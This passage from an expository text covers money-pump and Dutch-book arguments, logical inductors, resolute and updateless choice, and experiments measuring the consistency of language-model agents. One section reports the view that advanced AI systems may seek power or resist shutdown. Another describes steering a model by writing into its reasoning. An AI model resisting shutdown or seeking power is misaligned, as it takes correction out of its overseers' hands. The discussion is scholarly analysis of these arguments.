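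The usual ban on Dutch books rules out any agent that is unsure of a logical truth, so Garrabrant and colleagues replace it with a weaker one. Each day a reasoner posts a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence in a formal language, while a slow proof process adds theorems to a list. Traders buy and sell at the posted prices, and a share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader that runs on an efficient program can exploit it, where a program is efficient if its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

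Exploitation also has a special meaning. A trader exploits the reasoner if the trader's possible losses are limited but the possible winnings are unlimited. An outcome counts as possible on a given day if the theorems proved so far don't rule it out. *Logical Induction* (2016), a longer account of the same theory, gives the example of a reasoner that prices "1 + 1 = 2" at $0.50 forever. A trader who buys one share a day risks only a limited sum before the proof appears, and gains $0.50 every day afterwards.

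The boatbuilder would break this rule if her price never stopped swinging. A trader could repeatedly buy when it was near $0.50 and sell when it was near $0.70, making almost $0.20 each time at no risk in the long run. He would not need to know when the next swing was coming. *Logical Induction* uses this argument to prove that a logical inductor's price for any sentence eventually settles. The settled prices obey the laws of probability, and some computable procedure meets the criterion.

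A logical inductor also comes to satisfy a version of the martingale condition for changes that result from thinking. The gap between its current price for a sentence and the later price it expects shrinks toward zero over time, provided that an efficient program can generate the sentences. So in the long run it doesn't expect further thought to move its opinion in a particular direction.

This alone would not mean that a reasoner trusts its later self. A reasoner that gives a sentence a probability of 0.5 might expect to work out whether it is true and then become certain of the opposite, and its average later belief would still be 0.5. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove a stronger result, close to Reflection. When a logical inductor learns that its later probability for a sentence will be above p, it comes to give the sentence a probability of roughly p or more. They have to let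 the inductor see its later probability only approximately, because of sentences such as "my probability for this sentence tomorrow will be below 0.8". A reasoner that learned its probability tomorrow would be exactly 0.9 would know that this sentence was false, and would be right to disagree with its later self.

These guarantees hold in the limit, and Garrabrant and colleagues concede that the known bounds on how fast a logical inductor approaches it are poor. A reasoner could lose $0.20 on each of a million cycles, then stop losing money, and still meet the criterion, because $200,000 is a finite sum. The boatbuilder therefore can't use the theory to work out how much she might lose before September. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* notes that the theory also doesn't give useful estimates of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task. The ban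 covers only efficient traders, so a trader with much more computing power may still profit. Finally, a logical inductor only sets prices, and has no method for choosing between plans or deciding what to think about next.

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) deals with choices directly. Its agent faces a long sequence of decision problems and considers hypotheses about how to earn high rewards in them. The agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those that yield the rewards they predict. An agent with limited computing power can meet this standard without knowing all logical truths.

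One hypothesis for the boatbuilder might be that she gains by switching whenever the other plan looks 0.5 better. If the plans she is offered are always equally good, she will keep failing to gain by switching and should eventually stop relying on the hypothesis. But she must still test it occasionally, and each test may lead to another pointless switch. Since the standard applies to an endless sequence of decisions, she could also meet it after losing the full 3.1 units on her first 20 offers.

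## Keeping to a plan as protection

The boatbuilder's review schedule protects her only if she keeps to it when a trader offers her a deal. A resolute agent, of the kind Edward McClennen described, would keep to it without paying anyone to enforce it.

### A bet on black after heads

Jaffray's *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) describes a problem in which a sophisticated agent accepts a sure loss and a resolute agent avoids it. The problem uses a fair coin and Ellsberg's urn of 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow ones. Jaffray models the agent's dislike of ambiguity with weights that need not add up to one, but the simpler maxmin rule, based on the worst case, leads to the same choices.

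The agent first chooses "down" or "up". If it goes down, it gets $1 for certain, plus $100 if the coin lands heads and the ball is black, or if the coin lands tails and the ball is yellow. If it goes up, it sees the coin land before choosing a bet. After heads, it can bet on red, which pays $100 if the ball is red, or on black, which pays $2 for certain plus $100 if the ball is black. After tails, it has the same choice with yellow in place of black.

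| Plan | What it pays | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Down | $1, plus $100 on heads and black or tails and yellow | $34.33 |
| Up, then red either way | $100 on red | $33.33 |
| Up, then black after heads and yellow after tails | $2, plus $100 on heads and black or tails and yellow | $35.33 |

Before the toss, a bet that depends on the coin has a one in three chance of winning whatever the urn contains, because extra yellow balls make up for any shortage of black ones. After heads, this protection is gone. The urn may contain no black balls, so the bet on black is worth only $2, while the bet on red is worth $33.33.

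The sophisticated agent foresees that it would bet on red after either result of the coin toss. Going up is therefore worth $33.33 to it, so it goes down. But the plan in the bottom row pays $1 more than going down, whatever the results of the coin toss and the draw. The resolute agent adopts this plan and carries it out, betting on black after heads even though it would then rather bet on red.

Jaffray then changes the other parts of the tree so that going down pays nothing and the bet on yellow after tails becomes a second bet on black. The best plan at the start is now to bet on red either way, so the resolute agent bets on red after heads. It faces the same two bets after heads as before, but it chooses differently because of what it could have done after tails, so resolute choice violates separability.

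### Why a later self should cooperate

McClennen saw resolute choice as cooperation between an agent's present and future selves. On Rabinowicz's (2014) reading in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, the later selves should follow a plan because it is a reasonable compromise from which they all gain; adopting it does not by itself oblige them to. The urn problem fits this description. If the agent had gone down and the coin had landed heads, it would now hold $1 and a bet on black. Under the plan it holds $2 and the same bet, so even the self that would rather bet on red gains from cooperation.

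In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson answers that this comparison stops being relevant once the coin has landed, because the agent can no longer go down. Its only alternative to black is red, which it prefers. Its preferences already include everything it cares about, so choosing against them would be irrational. A resolute chooser can reply that agents persuaded by this argument end up $1 poorer in every case. Gustafsson grants that this may be a compelling reason to adopt the plan but denies that it is still a reason to carry it out.

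The resolute agent might avoid the conflict by changing its preferences when it adopts a plan. For example, the job candidate with cyclic preferences pays $20 to keep her contract because she would otherwise trade it away. If resolving to keep it makes her prefer it to the others, no later offer will tempt her. But this works only because she gives up her cyclic preferences, which concedes the argument against them. Gustafsson also thinks a decision tree should show the power to change one's preferences as a separate option, which an exploiter could then make expensive.

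His reply is similar if adopting the plan makes her unable to depart from it. She has then acquired a commitment that was not available in the original problem. People also seem quite able to break their plans.

She might instead care about keeping to her plan, or about not being the sort of person who gets money-pumped. "A, having kept my resolution" would then be a different outcome from plain A. Gustafsson considers it irrational to care about this for its own sake. Once a free contract is out of reach, the fact that she could have had it is a sunk cost. This reply seems too quick for people who value being reliable, since they may want to keep a resolution for the same reasons they want to keep a promise. It is stronger against an agent who cares only about contracts and money, as the candidate does in her story.

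### Deciding offer by offer

Rabinowicz argues that exploited agents are disunified, meaning that they decide on offers one at a time. A unified agent treats the whole series as one decision. If it can add up the results, it will never accept every offer when refusing them all would leave it with the same goods and more money. Unification protects agents that violate conditionalization or Reflection, as well as agents with cyclic preferences. Rabinowicz regards resolute choice as a limited and perhaps more realistic kind of unification, because a resolute agent could still depart from its plan but does not.

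A unified agent with cyclic preferences still needs an option it considers worth choosing, and the candidate ranks each of her three contracts below one of the others. Rabinowicz calls a cycle benign if the agent would nevertheless consider at least one option in the full set worth choosing, and vicious if it would not. The candidate can settle on A and keep it if her cycle is benign, but if it is vicious, she would consider none of the contracts worth choosing and so has no plan to be resolute about.

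Agents that look ahead can sometimes do without unification. In an example by Adam Elga, one ticket pays $25 if a coin lands heads and another pays $25 if it lands tails. Each costs $10, so buying both guarantees a gain of $5. Suppose an agent can say only that the probability of heads lies between 0.2 and 0.8, and it judges each ticket by the worst case. Either ticket alone is then worth 0.2 × $25 − $10 = −$5. If the agent considers the two tickets separately at the same moment, it refuses both. But if the seller offers them one after the other, the agent can foresee that after buying the first it would buy the second to secure the $5, so it buys both.

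Rabinowicz concludes that money pumps and Dutch books support only conditional advice. If an agent is going to decide on each offer separately, it should satisfy the axioms, because then deciding that way is safe. He considers this advice more important when offers are spread over time. To consider simultaneous bets separately, an agent would have to artificially ignore the other bets, but planning months of decisions together takes effort, and the agent may lack the self-control to carry out such a long plan.

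The philosopher Isaac Levi objected that an agent facing offers over time never has the option of refusing them all. It can refuse the present offer, but it can only predict how it will respond to later ones. Levi thought the money it loses is a kind of tax on its preferences, and that paying a tax is not irrational. Rabinowicz responded by changing the case so that the agent could decide on all the offers at the start but doesn't. Levi then blamed the agent for ignoring options it had. Rabinowicz finds this too demanding, because everyone who deliberates leaves some options out. If Levi is right, though, the loss is a reason not to decide piecemeal, and is no evidence about the preferences.

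### Limiting what later selves give up

Jaffray wanted a form of resolute choice that a computer could use to advise people. Comparing every plan at the start may take too long in a large tree, while backward induction with the agent's own preferences can lead to a sure loss. His method works in three steps:

1. Take many different sets of positive probabilities for the possible events. For each set, use backward induction to find the plan with the highest expected payoff. No other plan can do at least as well as this one in every case and better in some.
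2. Delete every branch of the tree that none of these plans uses.
3. Work backwards through the remaining tree with the agent's real preferences, but at each point consider only continuations that belong as a whole to one of the plans from step 1.

Without the restriction in step 3, each later self would pick its favourite from the moves that survived step 2. Jaffray shows that such an agent never pays to return to an earlier position or to avoid information. But moves from several good plans can combine into a bad one, and he constructs a tree in which the agent ends up with a sure loss.

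Under step 3, later selves may have to give up a lot, so Jaffray adds a limit. A later self accepts a continuation only if its value is within a fixed tolerance of the best continuation it knows it could have. In the urn problem, the bet on black is worth $31.33 less than the bet on red after heads, so an agent with a tolerance of $32 can carry out the plan it likes best.

With a tolerance of $10, the later selves insist on red. Step 2 has already deleted "down" because another plan always pays $1 more. The agent therefore goes up and bets on red either way. This plan avoids the sure loss, but at the start the agent valued it at $1 less than going down, so the first self now makes the sacrifice instead of the later ones. In other trees, no plan is acceptable to every self, so the procedure fails.

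### Options an agent cannot compare

A botanist has job offers from an Arctic research station (A) and a botanic garden in Lisbon (B). She doesn't prefer either job to the other, but she isn't indifferent between them. If she were, an extra $100 from either employer would make her prefer that job, and it doesn't. Gustafsson calls this a preferential gap. The completeness axiom, one of the assumptions behind expected utility theory, rules out such gaps.

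Suppose the botanist holds contract A. An exploiter offers to swap it for B, and says that if she accepts, he will then offer to swap B for A minus $100. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but if she makes both, she has her original contract back and is $100 poorer. Ruth Chang described a pump of this form in 1997. It is weaker than the pumps for cyclic preferences because the botanist's preferences don't require her to make either swap. If she stops at B, the exploiter has only traded one contract for another.

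The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed a rule that blocks the remaining way to exploit the botanist. Under this rule, an agent should never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. Once the botanist has turned down A, she will not take A less $100, so she keeps B.

Unlike the resolute agent in the urn problem, she never has to act against a preference to follow this rule, provided that her preferences are transitive and she foresees all the offers. Suppose that after turning down A she had to choose between X and Y, and the rule excluded X because X is worse than A. Choosing Y would go against her preferences only if Y were worse than X. But then Y would also be worse than A, and since she would have foreseen that both options were worse than A, she would have kept A.

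Gustafsson thinks the botanist's mistake comes earlier, when she gives up A. Going on offers her nothing that she prefers to A, and it might leave her with A less $100. He therefore defends a principle of precaution, on which she should refuse the first swap. He then constructs a pump for agents that follow this principle. The botanist again has A, and the exploiter makes a series of offers that ends when she accepts one:

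1. She can keep A for $100.
2. If she refuses, she can keep A for $200.
3. If she refuses again, she can have B for free.
4. If she refuses that too, she chooses between A for free and B less $100.

At the last point she might choose either option. Refusing B at the third point risks leaving her with B less $100 and cannot get her anything she prefers to B, so as a precaution she should take B. At the second point, then, she might either pay $200 for A or go on to B. Refusing the first offer risks that $200 fee, again with no prospect of anything she prefers. So she pays the $100, although she could have kept A for nothing.

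Thornley's rule stops this pump as well. The botanist will not pay $200 for A after refusing to pay $100 for it, and she will not take B minus $100 after refusing B. If she refuses the first offer, she can therefore end up only with A or B, free of charge, so she has no reason to pay.

Gustafsson objects to the idea that rationality requires such rules. When the botanist reaches the last point, B is no longer available, and she has no preference between A and B less $100. He therefore sees nothing irrational in taking B less $100. He makes the same objection to an approach that Rabinowicz described in 1995, on which an agent follows its plan unless it prefers not to. The objection helps his argument that preferential gaps are irrational, but it doesn't give the botanist any reason to break her rule. She can adopt the rule as a habit for settling choices that her preferences leave open.

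### Trading only for something better

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, suggested a simpler rule, under which agents with incomplete preferences trade only for something they strictly prefer to what they have. The botanist would then never swap A for B, so the first pump could not begin.

This rule fails if the later offer is an improvement. Suppose someone offers the botanist B in exchange for A, and will then offer her A plus $100 in exchange for B. She refuses the first swap because B is no better than A, but making both swaps would have left her with the same contract and an extra $100.

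Thornley's rule about refused options doesn't prevent this either, because she hasn't yet turned down A plus $100 when she decides to keep A. He therefore also considers a broader rule that covers whole series of trades. Under this rule, the agent discards any series if it prefers the result of another available series, and chooses freely among the rest.

| Rule | Offers of B, then A less $100 | Offers of B, then A plus $100 |
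|---|---|---|
| Trade only for something strictly better | Keeps A | Keeps A and misses the $100 |
| Never choose anything worse than what you turned down | Ends with A or B | May keep A and miss the $100 |
| Discard any series with a worse result than another | Ends with A or B | Ends with B or with A plus $100 |

Wentworth objects that real agents seldom know which offers are coming. If the botanist thinks there is an even chance of the second offer, she can treat the first swap as a lottery over what she would end up with. But she may be unable to compare that lottery with the Arctic, and so may still keep the Arctic. Thornley replies that keeping it doesn't show a defect in her preferences, since the swap might have left her with Lisbon, which she does not prefer to the Arctic. If she had no idea the second offer was possible, she missed the $100 in the way someone misses a prize by not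 buying the winning lottery ticket.

### Must capable artificial agents maximize expected utility?

The dispute about incomplete preferences bears on an argument about artificial intelligence. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) traces the argument to Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky. According to this argument, an agent that violates the axioms of expected utility is exploitable. Developers will work hard to make advanced systems competent, and an exploitable system is not fully competent. So advanced systems will satisfy the axioms and therefore behave as if they maximize expected utility. Some writers go on to predict that such systems will seek power or resist shutdown.

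Thornley objects that the theorems cited in support of this argument do not connect the axioms with exploitation. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proves that an agent satisfies completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity exactly when it can be represented as maximizing expected utility, but it doesn't show that violating these axioms leads to losses. Dutch book theorems do concern losses, but they constrain an agent's probabilities, not its preferences. Only money-pump arguments connect the preference axioms with exploitation, and they rely on assumptions about how the agent chooses.

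The botanist violates completeness, but her rule keeps her from losing anything to the money pumps for incomplete preferences. This also affects the case for transitivity, independence and continuity, because Gustafsson's arguments for them all depend on completeness. His argument against strictly cyclic preferences does not depend on it, so an agent with incomplete preferences may still have good reason to avoid such cycles.

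Bales raises a separate objection about continuity. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but would never give up B for a gamble between A and C, however small the risk of C. It will pay a penny to remove a 10 percent chance of C from a gamble that otherwise gives A, and it will pay the same to remove a one-in-a-trillion chance. These payments may be odd, but each one removes a risk of C, so the loss is not certain. Bales calls this quasi-exploitation and doubts that advanced systems would have to avoid it.

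Gustafsson also concedes that his argument for continuity is not quite a money-pump argument. He cites an agent that prefers whichever prospect is less likely to bring the worst outcome, and considers the next-worst outcome only to break ties. This agent satisfies the other three axioms and nobody can exploit it for a sure loss, but it does not maximize expected utility.

A defender of the argument can say that a system's internal workings don't matter as long as people can predict its behaviour as if it maximized expected utility. Bales suspects that the pump for completeness succeeds for this purpose. But the botanist's behaviour can differ visibly from that of any agent with complete preferences. She might swap A for B, later swap back, and then refuse to swap A for B plus $100. If she were indifferent between A and B, she would take the extra money. Her rule permits all three decisions,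 because A is not worse than anything she has turned down.

Wentworth offers a different defence, based on how agents come to have their preferences. If a designer, or a training process that penalizes losses, shapes an agent that cannot look ahead, filling in its preferential gaps beforehand might keep it from missing improvements. Thornley answers that this depends on which offers are likely. Suppose the agent chooses between A and B, and choosing one of them would lead to an improved version of the other. If the improved version is equally likely to be of A or of B, the agent misses it half the time, whatever preference the designer gives it. If there is a 60 percent chance that it is of A, the designer can reduce the misses to 40 percent by making the agent always choose B. To eliminate the misses, the designer has to make the agent look ahead, and then the agent no longer needs complete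 preferences.

This defence may still work for agents that face many similar offers and for which looking ahead takes a lot of effort. It supports the weaker claim that pressure to avoid losses favours complete preferences in some environments. Even if the full argument succeeded, we could not infer the system's goals from it. Bales suggests that finding out which goals, if any, such systems are likely to develop may sometimes matter more than modelling how they make decisions.

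### Choosing a policy before the news

A resolute agent learns what has happened, forms new preferences and then acts against them. In updateless choice, the agent doesn't form new preferences. It works out which policy, or complete rule for responding to what it might observe, looked best before any information arrived, and then follows that policy given what it has observed. It doesn't need to have planned beforehand, because it can work out afterwards what it would have planned. In the urn problem, it bets on black after heads.

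The drawback is that an updateless agent sometimes gives up money when it knows it will get nothing back. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and asks the agent for $100 if it lands tails. If it lands heads, he gives the agent $300, but only if a reliable predictor has said that the agent would have paid after tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $300 − 0.5 × $100 = $100, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. The updateless agent therefore pays the $100 when the coin lands tails.

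Even an agent that has expected-utility preferences and conditionalizes would abandon this plan after tails. Such agents normally keep to their plans, but here the payoff on one branch depends on what the agent would do on the other. Paying is not a sure loss, because only an agent that would pay after tails gets anything after heads. But someone who sees only the tails branch would find it hard to tell the updateless agent from the victim of a swindle.

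Real swindlers could take advantage of this policy. Suppose a fraction h of the people who make such requests are honest, while the rest always claim that the coin landed tails. If the agent cannot tell them apart, paying is worth

h × $100 − (1 − h) × $100

on average, so the policy makes sense only if more than half of them are honest. An updateless agent is therefore safe only if its starting probabilities are good, and it must work out a response to everything it might observe.

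### Whether past plans have authority

The philosopher Brian Hedden defends the opposite view, called time-slice rationality. According to Hedden, what an agent ought to believe or prefer at a given moment depends only on its state of mind at that moment. Its earlier attitudes may be useful evidence, but they have no more authority over it than another person's would. Christensen's comparison of one person at two times to a married couple fits this view well.

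A remembered plan can therefore matter on the time-slice view, but only as evidence. The boatbuilder has good reason to consult her earlier estimates, because each contains information that today's estimate may lack. In the urn problem, the earlier plan provides no new evidence, because after heads the agent knows everything it knew before and also how the coin landed. If the agent should still bet on black, the plan must have some authority beyond its value as evidence, which defenders of the time-slice view deny.

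The view also casts doubt on conditionalization, which requires an agent to fit today's probabilities to yesterday's. A defender of time slices can say instead that today's probabilities should fit the evidence the agent has today. The two rules usually give the same result, because agents remember most of what they learn. They give different results for the forgetful diner, who violates conditionalization but does nothing wrong on the time-slice view.

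Gustafsson takes a middle position. He accepts that rationality may require some agreement between different times, but thinks an agent can break such a requirement only by doing something wrong at a particular moment. A rule that prohibited a series of choices but none of the choices in it could not guide anyone, because nobody makes a whole series of choices at once. A resolute chooser would answer that the wrong choice is to abandon the plan. The disagreement is then about whether the agent that has seen the coin land heads, and would now rather bet on red, is wrong to do so.

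### What the agent has to remember

These protections require different amounts of memory. To follow Wentworth's rule, an agent needs to know only what it has now. To follow Thornley's rule about refused options, it must also remember what it refused. A resolute agent must remember its plan, including what it planned to do if it learned something new. An updateless agent can reconstruct its plan if it still has its original probabilities and preferences.

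If the botanist forgets that she once held A, her rule no longer stops her from swapping B for A minus $100. An exploiter who knows this can wait for her to forget. If she foresees this, she can follow Gustafsson's advice and refuse to give up A in the first place. Someone could also make her refuse A by falsely convincing her that she had once turned down A plus $1,000.

An accurate record can also mislead her when something unexpected happens. Suppose she turns down A and accepts B, and then the garden in Lisbon closes. The research station will still take her, but for $100 less, and her only alternative is unemployment. Both options are worse than A, which she turned down, so her rule forbids both. The proof that the rule never works against her preferences assumed that she knew every offer in advance, so she needs an exception for unexpected changes to her offers.

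An exploiter will try to make ordinary temptation look like new information. To tell the two apart, the agent can ask whether its plan already accounted for the new circumstance, and whether it would have trusted the new judgement beforehand, which is Maher's test. The botanist's plan assumed that the garden would stay open, so she should reconsider. The translator who corrects her arithmetic passes Maher's test too. The walker at the gate fails it if she planned to take the long route knowing she would be tired.

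The agent should also decide what to do if it breaks its plan. Rabinowicz distinguishes a plan of action, which lists the moves an agent intends to make, from a strategy, which also covers points the agent would reach only by breaking the plan. Suppose the candidate resolves to refuse all the dean's offers but gives in and swaps A for C. A plan of refusing everything and keeping A doesn't cover what to do once she holds C. A strategy can include keeping C and refusing the next swap, so that one lapse doesn't also cost her the $20.

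## How steady the plans and preferences of language-model agents are

The job candidate has the preferences her story gives her, but researchers have to infer a language model's preferences from its answers. A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. A language-model agent is a language model set up so that some of its output counts as action, such as a move, a purchase or the acceptance of an offer. An exploiter would want to know whether such an agent drops its plans, whether its beliefs drift in a direction he can predict, and whether it prices the same thing consistently. Several recent experiments measure these things, though none of them includes an exploiter.

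### Changing direction before moving

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and may change which answer they favour as they write. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) counted these changes in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, using gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small model that anyone can download. The model had to cross a 9 × 9 grid, picking up a key to open a door on the way to a goal. Before each move it saw the whole grid and whether it had the key, then wrote its reasoning and chose one of four directions.

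The researchers cut the reasoning off at up to 80 points per move. At each point they added a phrase that forced an immediate answer, and recorded the probability of each direction. Over 1,276 moves, the favoured direction changed 6.0 times on average before it settled, typically about halfway through the reasoning. The probability of the model's final choice rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. Even when that probability was above 0.9, the favoured direction had an 8.9 percent chance of changing again.

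An exploiter can't profit from these changes, because the grid agent makes each move only after it has finished reasoning, whereas the boatbuilder trades at each change of mood. If the grid agent had to make a binding trade, at $1 each, every time its favourite changed, it would pay about $6 a move. An agent that booked and cancelled flights while still working out an itinerary would be in that position.

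The changes are not evidence of dynamic inconsistency either, because an answer forced out of unfinished reasoning is hardly a plan the agent has adopted. Some of the changes may also reflect a habit of favouring "right". Before any reasoning, the model gave "right" an average probability of 0.66 on the moves where it ended up choosing that direction, but gave "up" and "down" only 0.14 on the moves where it ended up choosing those. If the model starts out favouring "right", it has to change its answer at least once whenever it ends up choosing another direction.

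The experiment provides little evidence about whether the agent keeps to a route it has chosen, because the model saw none of its earlier moves or reasoning and had to work out the route again at every step. If it followed the same route throughout, it did so by reaching the same conclusion each time.

### Acting on what it believes

Dutch book arguments assume that an agent bets as its beliefs recommend. Okcu and colleagues tested a similar link between belief and action by asking the model simple questions during its reasoning, such as whether there was a wall to its left. They compared its answers to six of these questions before and after 682 changes in the direction it favoured. At least one answer went from right to wrong or from wrong to right in only 14 cases. The favoured direction changed from a best move to a worse one in 161 cases, and all six answers stayed correct in 66 of these.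 In three other moves they examined, the model walked into a wall even though it correctly answered that the way was blocked.

These findings suggest that the model often had the information it needed but did not use it. However, it answered the questions separately from choosing its move, so the questions may have brought up information it had not considered when choosing. Someone can also change their mind about the best route through a maze without revising their beliefs about where the walls are, just as the translator corrected her sum without learning anything about the book.

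The gap in the paper's title is a measure of how badly a move fits the model's beliefs:

gap = expected value of the best move − expected value of the move made

The researchers estimated the model's beliefs from its internal activity and its values from its past choices. On their scale, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to move without reasoning and 0.268 when it reasoned first. Its moves therefore fitted its estimated beliefs better after reasoning, even though those beliefs had become less precise. However, when the model reasoned first, the estimated values predicted only 45.2 percent of its moves from unfamiliar positions, so part of the gap may come from errors in the estimates.

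Researchers could change the model's favourite by adding a sentence to its reasoning that said, without giving a reason, that its second choice was correct. The favourite always switched to that choice when the direction the model would eventually have chosen had a probability below 0.7, and it switched 62.5 percent of the time when that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the favourite only 9.6 percent of the time. An exploiter who could write into an agent's reasoning would have little need for a money pump. The experiment does not measure the smaller influence of an exploiter who can only make offers.

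### Beliefs that drift during reasoning

By the martingale condition, an agent should not expect its belief to move in a particular direction. In *Martingale Score* (2025), He, Shirado and colleagues tested whether language models meet this condition as they reason. They collected a model's beliefs about many questions and fitted the equation

change in belief = M × starting belief + constant + error

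If the starting beliefs don't predict the changes, M is zero. If M is positive, high starting beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. For example, if M is 0.1 and beliefs that start at 0.5 stay there on average, a belief of 0.8 will rise by 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 on average, and a belief of 0.2 will fall by the same amount.

The study covered six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick. They answered forecasting questions, debated opinions from the online forum ChangeMyView, and used a scientific paper's summary and reviews to decide whether a conference should accept it. Each model did each task under three conditions: with no special instructions, with instructions to think critically, and with instructions to favour its first opinion. When the models reasoned step by step, M was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model,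 task and condition.

| Task | Average M | Average rise from a belief of 0.8, if 0.5 stays put |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.037 | 0.011 |
| Opinions from ChangeMyView | 0.103 | 0.031 |
| Accepting papers | 0.086 | 0.026 |

These figures are for a single step of reasoning, so the drift may add up over a long answer. Telling the models to think critically made little difference overall. The average M was 0.072 with that instruction and 0.075 with none. When two copies of a model instead debated each forecasting question from opposite sides, M was negative in 12 of 18 combinations but not statistically distinguishable from zero in any of the 18.

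A trader who knew about the drift could buy a bet that pays $1 from the agent at $0.80 and sell it back one step later at $0.83 on average. The agent would lose three cents per bet on average, but the loss would not be certain, because the trader would lose money whenever the agent's belief fell. The agent would also have to trade while it was still reasoning.

The boatbuilder breaks the martingale condition in the opposite way from an entrenched model. Her probability falls from 0.7 to 0.5 and rises from 0.5 to 0.7, so her M is −2. A trader would profit from her by betting on reversals, and from an entrenched model by betting that its probability will keep moving in the same direction.

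In this study, GPT-4o estimated the models' beliefs from their written reasoning. Random errors in these estimates can't explain the positive scores, because a starting belief that GPT-4o overestimated would tend to be followed by a lower estimate, which pushes M down. A change in tone is harder to rule out. If a model writes cautiously at first and firmly at the end, its text will seem to become more confident even if it had settled on its answer from the start. Two human readers agreed fairly well with GPT-4o, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.72 on about 20 problems each, but the same change in tone could have misled them.

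A model that starts out too cautious would also have a positive score, because good reasoning should move its beliefs away from the middle. If caution were the cause, higher scores should go with better forecasts. But He and colleagues found that on the forecasting questions, the combinations with scores further from zero tended to be less accurate. They did not find this link for the decisions on papers, and opinions from ChangeMyView have no correct answers to check them against.

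### Waiting for a larger reward

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) adapts the marshmallow test, which offers a child one marshmallow now or two later, for language models. At each of 20 steps, an agent could take a reward of 1, which ended the run, or wait; if it waited through every step, it received 2. The researchers ran the test 84,540 times on eight models. They report that 17.6 percent of agents took the smaller reward, but their counts, 14,025 out of 84,540, give 16.6 percent.

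Agents that took the smaller reward may not have abandoned a plan, because they were not asked for one beforehand. The paper gives an initial rate of 6.2 percent, which suggests that about a third of those who took the smaller reward did so at the first opportunity. These agents may simply have been impatient. An exponential discounter whose factor is below 0.966 per step values a reward of 2 after 20 steps at less than a reward of 1 now, so it will take the 1 immediately.

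The agents that waited for a while and then gave in are more puzzling, because neither exponential discounting nor present bias accounts for them. Each step an agent waits brings the larger reward closer, while the smaller one remains available immediately. If waiting is worthwhile with 20 steps to go, it is even more worthwhile with ten. So an agent that uses any of the usual discounting formulas and knows how long the wait is should take the smaller reward at once or never. An agent that doesn't know might reasonably stop expecting the larger reward and give in. Present bias can explain the person who plans to wait for $110 and then takes $100, because both of her payments are a month away at first.

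Occasional random choices could also produce this pattern. If every agent that got past the first step had a 0.7 percent chance of taking the reward at each later step, about 12 percent of them would take it before the end, which matches the reported rates. But the eight models differ too much to share a single error rate. Bogdanov and colleagues describe gpt-oss-20b and Llama-3.1-8B as prone to early failures, and Claude 3 Haiku and Qwen3-235B as more reliable.

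The instructions may have caused many of the failures. The researchers told agents to act as a child, an adult or a senior, and to crave marshmallows, like them or be neutral about them. Only one of the 16 combinations left both traits unspecified. A model told to be a child who craves marshmallows may eat one because the role seems to call for it. The agents' explanations fit their roles. Agents playing children mentioned craving or impulse in 53.8 percent of their explanations for taking the reward, while those playing seniors weighed costs and benefits in 63.8 percent of theirs. Of the agents that gave in during the last six steps, 19.7 percent blamed tiredness or boredom. These explanations seem more likely to come from stories about people waiting than from any effect of 14 steps on a language model.

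Longer arguments were no more consistent than shorter ones. The researchers found support for both waiting and eating in 0.43 percent of the explanations that used words such as "because" and "however" least, and in 1.89 percent of those that used them most. The association is weak, with a correlation of only 0.04, and a text with more argument has more room for a contradiction.

All eight models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama-3.1-8B, are small or old by current standards, so the failure rate is a poor guide to what the strongest models of 2026 would do.

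### Separating preferences from lapses

An agent that takes the smaller reward may prefer it, may not have looked far enough ahead, or may have made a mistake. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts try to distinguish such explanations by fitting them together to an agent's choices. Their agents played games of one to five rounds with a scripted partner whose rule they knew. In one game, each player decided how many of ten tokens to put into a shared fund. The agent's utility depends on its own payoff, its partner's payoff, the inequality between them and the effect on the environment.

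The probability that the agent chooses an action a, out of n possible actions, is

P(a) = (1 − ε) × [(1 − ω) × p_full(a) + ω × p_one(a)] + ε/n

Here p_full is the probability of choosing a when the agent considers all the remaining rounds, and p_one is the probability when it considers only the current one. The weight ω is how often it considers only the current round, and ε is how often it lapses and picks at random. Three more parameters describe how heavily the agent discounts later rounds, how reliably it picks the action with the higher value, and how strongly it tends to repeat its last action. In the marshmallow task, which has two actions, a lapse rate ε of 1.4 percent would give the 0.7 percent chance of a stray choice at each step.

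If ω is between 0 and 1, the agent can be dynamically inconsistent even though its preferences never change. It may look ahead in one round and give something up for a later benefit, then ignore the future in the next round and throw that benefit away. An exploiter could gain from this only if he could make the right offer when the agent was not looking ahead, or could easily repeat his offers until such a moment came. The agent's tendency to repeat an action would make this harder, much as the boatbuilder's margin does.

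Abels and colleagues tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. Their full model predicted the agents' new choices better than versions that assumed perfect planning. A model fitted to one game also predicted choices in the others with some success, which suggests that the estimated preferences are more than a by-product of a single game. But each fit assumes that preferences stay the same from round to round. If an agent's preferences changed during a game, the fit would probably treat the change as lapses or imprecision.

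Two agents can therefore fail equally often for different reasons, and an exploiter would have to treat them differently. If an agent picks at random one time in 50, the exploiter can profit by repeating an offer, as long as he loses nothing when the agent refuses. If the agent reliably reverses a particular preference at a particular stage, the exploiter needs to make his two offers only once.

### A job that pays less than unemployment benefit

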